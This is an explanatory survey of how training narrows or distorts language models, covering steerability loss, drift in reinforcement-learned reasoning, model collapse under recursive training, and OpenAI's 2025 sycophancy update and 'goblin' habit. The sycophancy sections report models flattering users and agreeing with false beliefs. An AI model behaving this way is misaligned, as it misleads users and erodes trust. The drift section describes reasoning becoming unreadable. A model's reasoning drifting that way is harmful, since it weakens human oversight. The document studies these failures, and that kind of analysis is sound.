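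A test for contradictions between answers gave a different result. The reasoning model's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the instruction model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions reflect a real range of opinions or inconsistency. They measured only the statistical spread of a model's answers, which they distinguish from the range of perspectives in them.

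The variety of a model's outputs can differ greatly from the variety of views they contain. Text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time to "Are bugs real?", and the reply was that there are many views. A model that answers every question about abortion with one fixed summary of five positions has an effective number of outputs of 1, but shows users five positions. Conversely, 16 essays with different openings, examples and jokes could all recommend the same tax policy.

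Giving the same answer can also be the right way to express uncertainty. A model that judges a claim 80% likely to be true should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five. Nor does text-davinci-002's tendency to give 97 as a random number show that it cared about 97. Uniform outputs are good evidence of what a model gives users by default. To learn about its values, researchers at least need to know whether the same leaning appears across topics and kinds of question, and whether the model can answer differently when asked.

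### From a default to an inability

Dierking and colleagues tested both in controlled experiments. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as putting the individual or the group first. They trained twelve copies of each model, one towards each end of each value. They left all the questions about work and family out of training to test whether training on other topics carried over.

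Each copy was tested in two ways, before and during training. In the first test, the model answered the question without further instructions. In the second, the prompt described one end of the value and told the model to answer accordingly, whatever it would otherwise recommend. The second test measures steerability, a model's ability to adopt a perspective when instructed. A model passed on a question only if it could follow the instructions for both ends of the value.

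Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' default choices. Well before the end of the first pass through the training data, they chose the favoured side on nearly all the questions they had not seen, even where a model had first leaned the other way. The preference also carried over to questions about work and family, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. This is better evidence of a change in something like a value than 16 similar summaries, because the models can't have memorized answers to questions they had never seen. But these are still stated choices in imaginary situations, and the researchers trained for this shift by making every example favour the same side.

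The models started out highly steerable in both directions but became less so as training continued, which the researchers had not asked for. Both RLHF and DPO reduced steerability, and weaker KL penalties reduced it further. When steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the model picked the favoured side no matter which side the prompt requested. Written answers stayed steerable for longer. Some copies that could no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

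A model might fail this test because it refuses to give the opposing answer or because it can no longer identify which answer that is. To distinguish these causes, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which option expressed it, a task that doesn't require endorsing either side. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the options. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

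The researchers then took the final copies of one model, Llama-3.1, whose recognition and steerability were both close to zero, and trained them only on recognition questions. After a few updates, both abilities rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their one-sided default. Recovery this fast suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing view hard to reach but had not erased it. It doesn't prove that models fail to adopt a view because they fail to recognize it. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on recognition may have directly improved steerability.

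In Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, the problem was milder. Models kept repeating one solution but could easily find the others when given clues. Here, enough one-sided training damaged the models' ability to produce alternatives, even on request. A user can't tell the two problems apart without asking for something else. Neither problem settles what a model values, because losing the ability to produce some kinds of output doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values have improved.

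In Dierking and colleagues' proposed remedy, which adds a second penalty for straying from a chosen mix of perspectives, no perspective in the mix disappears merely because the KL penalty becomes weak. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, each perspective's share approaches a fixed limit:

share ∝ target share × exp(best reward for that perspective / weight of second penalty)

Suppose the target is an even split, and one perspective's best answer has a reward 0.405 higher than the other's, which is the gap a 60% majority produces. If the second penalty has a weight of 1, the favoured perspective gets 60% of the answers. If the weight is 0.1, it gets 98.3%, the same share as under ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty of that weight. The method therefore works only if developers keep the second penalty strong. In two small trials, the method moved a model's answers on one value closer to the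 target mix while rewards pushed its answers on another value to one side.

### Too much variety

Whether a model's answers are too uniform depends on how varied they should be. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people using the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If 80% of people answer yes and 20% no, two people give the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that answers yes 95% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.905, about a third more often than people do. A model that answers yes half the time does so with probability 0.5, which makes it too varied by this standard.

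Instruction-trained models can produce too much variety as well as too little. Skobelev and colleagues had four small instruction-trained models write 32 programs for each of about 2,600 programming problems, and compared them with programs that people had submitted. Two Gemma models wrote programs that were too alike, and two Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from errors, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all been accepted as correct.

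Further fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. On opinion surveys, one Qwen model started near the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning on real survey answers cut its effective number of answers by more than half on one survey. It recovered with more data, and beyond about 3,000 examples its typical result was within 10% of the human level.

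Skobelev and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into parts. Random differences between training runs and systematic errors both tend to make a model too uniform. But if a model starts out giving too little probability to people's most common answers, that error tends to make it too varied. With little data, either effect can be larger. In an experiment with an artificial language, small models that started from random settings were too varied after the least training and, in most cases, too uniform after more. Imitation therefore has no built-in tendency to keep narrowing towards a single answer, but this preserves variety only if the examples are broad.

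### Reasoning that no reward constrains

Training can also leave part of a model's output with no target. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the working can change in any way that doesn't make the answer worse. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines "language drift" in this working, meaning a growing departure from ordinary human language, including words that no longer mean what they usually mean. One of the paper's models, working on a problem about grooming a dog, confused the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog.

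They proved that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far the working can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of examples. The proof doesn't show how far the working usually drifts, so they trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, five times with each method. They then gave other language models the opening part of each solution, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. They took an easier guess to mean more readable working.

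Llama and Gemma models' written reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when Sullivan and Koller compared copies with similar accuracy. A Qwen model showed almost no difference. The researchers think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing once it had given an answer. They suggest that Llama and Gemma had to discover something new, and that their language changed in the process. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one model with two others on a single set of problems.

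The drift had no common direction. Llama models trained with the same reinforcement learning from different random starts were worse at reading one another's written reasoning than their supervised counterparts were, and the same was true of Gemma models. If one preferred style had taken over, the models would have found one another's reasoning easier to read. This differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which drives every ignored attribute to its minimum because that frees resources for the attributes that count. Readable reasoning need not use up anything the reward depends on, so nothing pushes it consistently one way. Removing a restraint narrows a system only if some other pressure favours one option; otherwise, the system may drift in no consistent direction.

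Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because their definition of drift covers final answers as well as reasoning. A model that always gives the right answer counts as drifting away from people, who sometimes get it wrong, even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller do cite a practical case consistent with their conclusion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing the mixture made the text more readable but the model somewhat worse at its tasks.

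## Models trained on their own outputs, 2023 to 2026

Olmo 3's reasoning line lost most of its variety in a single round of training on other models' answers. In 2023 researchers began to test what happens after many rounds, when each model's outputs become the next model's training data. AI-generated text and images were spreading across the web, where developers collect much of their data, so future models might enter such a loop by accident.

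Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the result of training models on their own outputs "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint. The version published in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its outputs look little like the original data and often vary much less.

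In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage in the training set, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. The researchers repeated this for nine generations, in five separate runs. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average error in predicting the next token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely options for each token. The first model scored 34 on real articles, and models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

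The later models produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also made more errors, including sequences that the first model would never have produced. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Some of this loss came from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that this method over-represents common text even if the model has learned the data perfectly.

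In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) studied image generators in three kinds of training loop. One used only generated images, another added the same real images in each generation, and the third added new real images in each generation. They concluded that without enough fresh real data, either the quality or the diversity of the images keeps falling, and that the decline is noticeable within a few generations. They named this Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

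### Narrowing without a preference

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can narrow their range even if nothing in the process favours one output over another. We can see this by fitting a bell curve to n measurements, drawing n new measurements from the curve, fitting a new curve to those, and repeating. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the curve's width.

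If we knew the true mean, the average squared distance from it would equal the true variance, σ², on average. But we have to use the sample's own mean, which sits in the middle of the sample and so makes the distances look smaller. The sample mean misses the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average, and the estimate falls short by exactly this amount:

expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

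Suppose each generation fits a curve to n samples from the previous one by maximum likelihood, the standard method. Each generation then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. With n = 10,000, about 95% remains after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. However, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random errors multiply, so a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends up at 75% of its original value. A few chains of models reach very large variances, which keep the average constant, while nearly all the others shrink. With n = 100, a typical chain has about 0.6% of its variance left after 500 generations. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating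 MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that correcting the bias still slows the collapse.

Words and categories disappear in a similar way. If a word makes up 2% of a text, a new text of 100 words has a 13% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on the new text can't bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that how long a word lasts is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that appeared 50 times should last about five times as long as one that appeared 10 times.

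A common word has no tendency to gain share, so this isn't preference amplification. Chance also decided the split in the urn with g = 1, but that split lasted because every ball stayed in the urn. If we emptied the urn after each round and refilled it with 100 draws from the old mixture, one colour would eventually fill the urn.

Sampling alone causes very slow loss when datasets are large. Suresh and colleagues found that a bell curve loses its spread over roughly as many generations as there are training examples, which could mean millions for a model trained on millions of examples. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, note that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, while the diversity of generated images falls quickly. They trained an image generator on 32,768 real images, then trained each new generator on images from the previous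 one. Early generators produced new images, but later ones could only copy their training images.

The images bunched into many tight clusters, but their overall range stayed about the same, so a measure of overall spread would have missed most of the narrowing. The clustering sharply lowered the entropy of the training data, and entropy predicted how original a generator's images would be much better than variance did.

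### Keeping the old data

Most early experiments replaced the old training data in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues considered it more realistic to add each generation's outputs to all the earlier data, since old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear.

In one experiment, researchers trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, a newly initialized model learned from the available stories and then wrote a collection as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the earlier ones, later models got worse at predicting the original kind of text. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment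 shows that a loop can preserve its starting data even when that data came from models.

Keeping the old stories made the collection larger in every generation, so the extra data might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger number of new ones each generation. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered.

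To explain the results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed linear regression, in which a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T examples with random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After t generations, the expected error is

replacing the data: c × t

keeping all the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

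When each generation's data replace the previous generation's, each generation adds its full error to the earlier errors. When data accumulate, generation t supplies only 1/t of the training set, so its noise shifts the model by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the squared error that one generation adds when data are replaced. If the original data are dropped and the supply of generated examples grows, the added error shrinks only as 1/t, and the total has no limit.

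| Generations | Replace old data | Replace with ever more generated data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error. By generation 100, real data make up 1% of the accumulated training set, yet the error has almost stopped growing.

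The same change keeps the bell curve from collapsing. If every fit uses all the data so far, generation t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, more than 98% of the variance remains on average, no matter how many generations follow.

### What counts as collapse

Several researchers still argue that keeping real data only delays or softens collapse. Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues use MAD for outputs that keep moving further from the real data, even if the distance has a limit. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls the problem "mitigated" if performance levels off below that of the first model, and "prevented" only if it doesn't fall. By that standard, accumulation only mitigates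 the problem in the regression model, because the error settles 64% above the first model's. The TinyStories models did better, with no rise in error.

An even stricter test is whether training on some generated data is as good as training on real data alone. Shabgahi and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% generated data in the training set caused collapse, and a larger dataset did not reliably prevent it. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound, because a model trained in a loop can have a stable error and still do worse than one that never saw generated data.

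The two sides also make different assumptions about which data are kept. Alemohammad and colleagues mostly used a fixed number of images from the latest generator and discarded earlier generated ones. Keeping all the data offers more protection, but each generation takes more compute to train. A compromise that takes less compute is to train on a fixed-size sample from the whole pool, though the original data have less influence as the pool grows.

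*When AI Eats Itself* (2024) claims that adding real data, whether fixed or fresh, offers "only temporary relief", mainly because high-quality real data are scarce and developers may struggle to keep the right balance. That is a fair concern about supply, but it doesn't show that a steady supply would fail. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. Collapse is irreversible in a closed loop that has lost a rare case, but developers who still have the original data can train on it again.

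Average error can also hide a loss of breadth. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on about 200,000 photographs of faces and found that keeping the old data greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The later generators still produced both men and women, but seemed to have stopped producing faces with glasses or other accessories. This loss resembles the early collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe, and it barely changes the average error over all faces.

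### How much fresh data a loop needs

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that an idealized model trained repeatedly on its own outputs, with no fresh data, ends up producing a single output forever. A steady share of fresh data, however small, prevents this complete collapse. The outputs then match the real data on average but fluctuate more than real data would.

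A loop with two possible outputs shows how little may be enough. If each generation replaces the last but includes f fresh examples, and these are a small part of the total, the long-run average chance that two outputs differ is about

2f / (1 + 2f)

of its original level. One fresh example per generation keeps about 67% of the variety, and ten keep about 95%. This is true whether each generation has 1,000 examples or a million, so what counts is the number of fresh examples, not their percentage. But the formula assumes that models learn perfectly and reproduce what they learned without bias.

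When models make learning errors, the share of fresh data affects how much those errors accumulate. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that work by gradually removing noise. If α is the share of fresh data, the fraction of an error's effect that remains after m generations is roughly (1 − α)^(2m). With 10% fresh data, about 12% remains after ten generations. If every generation adds an error of the same size, the combined effect builds up to about 5.3 times that of a single error with 10% fresh data, but only about 1.3 times with 50%.

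In a simulation with clustered data points, outputs stayed stable over 20 generations with 90% fresh data and degraded moderately with 50%. With 10%, they degraded badly, but the clusters dispersed rather than narrowing to a single output.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) identifies one cause of this blurring. For numerical reasons, diffusion models stop just before they have removed all the noise, so each generation blurs the data a little more, even if it learns perfectly. If a fixed share α of the training data is fresh, the loop settles on a mixture of copies that have been blurred different numbers of times. The average is 1/α, or two times at 50% fresh data and ten at 10%. The blurring affects fine details most. Stopping closer to the end in each later generation removes the cumulative effect, at least when learning is error-free.

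Preserving rare cases may take much more fresh data than averages suggest. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained generators on 128 examples, some fresh and some from the previous generator. They counted a run as a failure if, after six rounds, the most typical examples of a rare category had fallen below half their original share. In one test on clothing images, with bags as the rare category and noise added to the generated data, keeping the risk of failure at 20% took somewhere between 72 and 112 fresh examples out of 128 (56–88%).

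The category as a whole could still look well represented while its most typical images became rarer. In one case, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, although the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed some images of other items into the category and moved typical bags towards its edge.

The share of generated data that a training loop can safely use depends on how well its models learn. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that a loop can remain stable with any fixed share below 100% if the model starts close to its best possible fit and that fit is close enough to the real data. An earlier proof had covered only shares up to a third.

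Models can also train on one another's outputs. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* that the safe amount of generated data depends on how the models are connected, and that sharing data tends to make them more alike. If a model trained on French recipes shares data with one trained on Japanese recipes, each may stay stable while their recipes become more similar. As with the podcast listeners, one model's range could even widen while the differences between models shrink.

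Developers can slow collapse without adding more fresh data. Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a model is unusually confident when it predicts text it wrote, so they changed the training rule to ignore any token the model already predicts with high confidence. In their tests, models could train on 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing. The rule acts as a restoring force because training stops strengthening predictions that are already confident. However, when the model is a simple bell curve, ignoring too many high-confidence cases can make the curve widen without limit.

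### When people pick the outputs

People rarely publish everything a model produces. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each prompt, and users choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users chose this way. A model trained on such data learns from the users' taste as well as from the previous model.

Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens if this continues. In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(reward), where the reward represents how much people like it. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large, each round gives

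new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward)

After t rounds of picking, the exponent is t × reward, as in RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1, even if nobody trains a reward model or intends to change the model's behaviour.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer picture A to picture B, and the first model produces each half the time. If people pick from large batches, A's share reaches 98.3% after ten rounds, the same share as when developers kept moving the RLHF anchor. If they pick from pairs, A's share rises more slowly, to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. Picking from fewer options leaves more to chance, since a person who sees two copies of B has to choose B.

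Without real data, the process continues until every remaining output has the highest reward available. In Ferbach and colleagues' proof, the average of exp(reward) rises each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance, so it stops rising only when all outputs have the same reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. With a finite number of examples, though, random sampling would gradually eliminate some of these outputs too.

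Training a model on the outputs people choose is the closest case here to preference amplification, because each round makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they chose. The amplification is also runaway unless several outputs tie as people's favorite. But the preference belongs to the people choosing, and their tastes don't change. Experiments that start with a trait and repeatedly train a model on its own outputs test more directly whether the model's own leanings grow.

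Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator trained on 50,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and a simulated picker kept 2,500. When the picker favoured pictures that a classifier recognized as aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. In another test, the picker favoured pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever their category. Although this rule did not target any category, the categories still became increasingly unequal, because some were easier for the classifier to identify than others.

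Progressive Charlestown's *Synthetic Data Could Lead To "Model Collapse"* (2024), which reprints an announcement of Alemohammad and colleagues' results, explains that selecting a model's best outputs for training preserves quality for more generations but makes diversity fall faster. Someone who judged the images one at a time might therefore miss the damage and think the process was working well.

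Real data limit the effect of selection, but a trickle is no longer enough. In the example with pictures A and B, suppose that each round also includes real data split evenly between the two. A's share then settles at these levels:

| Share of real data | Picks from pairs | Picks from large batches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 79% | 87% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |

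A few fresh examples can undo sampling loss because its direction is random. Selection pushes the same way every round, so fresh examples must make up a substantial share of the data to counter it, however large the dataset is.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in real data keeps the model within a fixed distance of that data while still raising the average reward. The guarantee holds only if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs people choose from, so the limit is a quarter when they choose from four pictures. The loop may also be safe beyond that limit. In their test with the confidence-based picker, a third of the data was picked pictures and the rest was real, and the categories stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

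Real data may not be enough if someone selects outputs to do harm. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who distorted the selection in a similar loop. Adding real pictures moved the generator back towards the original mix of categories, but a limited number of them did not offset the attack.

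## Two OpenAI training failures, 2025 and 2026

Selection can distort a model even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI has described two cases in which its own training distorted widely used models. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from November 2025 OpenAI noticed its models mentioning goblins increasingly often.

### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

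OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a change in rewards. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer, and the result depends on their relative weights. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

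A modest change in how the reward signals are weighted can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the main signal has only 60%, the honest answer trails by 0.2. With an anchor that gives both answers equal probability and a penalty weight of 0.1, the RLHF optimum gives the honest answer 98% of the time at the 80% weighting and 12% of the time at the 60% weighting.

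The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test. They seemed to like it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back each day. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well.

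The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before the release.

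Users began complaining immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But that version, from late March, was sycophantic too, so restoring it undid only the latest shift. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the late March one.

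OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Spotify may have a commercial reason to resist narrowing, but the sycophantic version did better in OpenAI's A/B test.

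This is a documented case of a company weakening a check on its model, but the diagnosis is OpenAI's own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data mattered compared with the other changes. It also did not explain whether the main signal was a restoring force or only a fixed deduction for flattery.

### When training amplifies agreement

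Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They divide the anchor's possible answers into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it, and average exp(reward / penalty weight) over each group. Their result for the RLHF optimum amounts to

new odds of agreeing = anchor's odds × (average for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers)

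Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average exponential weight. When the KL penalty is strong, this usually means that they also have the higher average reward. When it is weak, the few highest-scoring answers get most of the weight, and these may belong to the group with the lower average reward.

For example, suppose the anchor agrees half the time and every correcting answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but the tenth is unusually charming and has a reward of 3. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.3, yet a weak enough penalty makes the model agree almost always:

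| Penalty weight | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

A developer who tested this reward with a strong penalty would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model already confident of the facts should shift very little, because it gives few agreeing answers that training could amplify. A weak penalty limits this protection. If the anchor agrees only 1% of the time and agreeing answers score 0.405 higher (the gap that a 60% majority of raters produces), training with a penalty weight of 0.1 raises the share of agreeing answers to 37%.

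The gap between the two groups' average rewards comes from the raters. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. The raters' bias towards agreement favours whichever side the user takes, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side of a debate doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. This is plausible but untested. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

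To see how common such a bias is, the researchers took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they had another model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but stronger optimization would make answers worse on the others.

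Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. They produced the two groups of answers by giving the model different instructions, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

Their proposed correction is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

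deduction = penalty weight × ln(average for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no deduction is needed. Otherwise, the deduction returns the odds of agreeing to exactly those of the anchor. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the anchor, the resulting model stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the example with the charming answers, a penalty weight of 0.1 gives a deduction of about 1.8, even though agreeing answers already score 0.7 lower on average.

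The correction preserves whatever sycophancy the anchor already had, as OpenAI's return to its March version did. It also requires a program that detects both a false belief and agreement with it, and training may produce forms of agreement that the program misses. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their smaller correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

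### A reward for goblins

The second failure began with ChatGPT using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this did not look especially alarming at the time. Gizmodo reported that by GPT-5.4, in March 2026, some users were complaining that "goblin" came up in "almost every conversation".

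ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

OpenAI then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions were in other responses. During training, use of the words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI applied the reward only with that prompt.

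OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The model uses that habit more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to repeat the habit.

The first three steps are ordinary reinforcement learning, and the last two make it a loop by feeding the model's outputs back in as training data. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also unusually common. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

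OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it was never released with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

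The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the loop, but the original reward may also have contributed, since it may still have been in use when training began. OpenAI does not say how much of the rise came from recycled answers and how much from the reward.

### Why the habit spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested part of this by fine-tuning two small open models on answers that mention goblins. When the system prompt during training was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. One model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others. The second did so in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 51% under others.

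When the system prompt was instead the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where goblins were about 62 percentage points more common than under others. This suggests that training on one personality may not be enough to spread a habit. But when a model had already learned the habit with no system prompt, further goblin training under specific prompts also strengthened it elsewhere, from 46% of answers to 68%. Recycled answers could have prepared OpenAI's models similarly by making goblins part of their ordinary style. However, Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on much larger models may spread habits differently.

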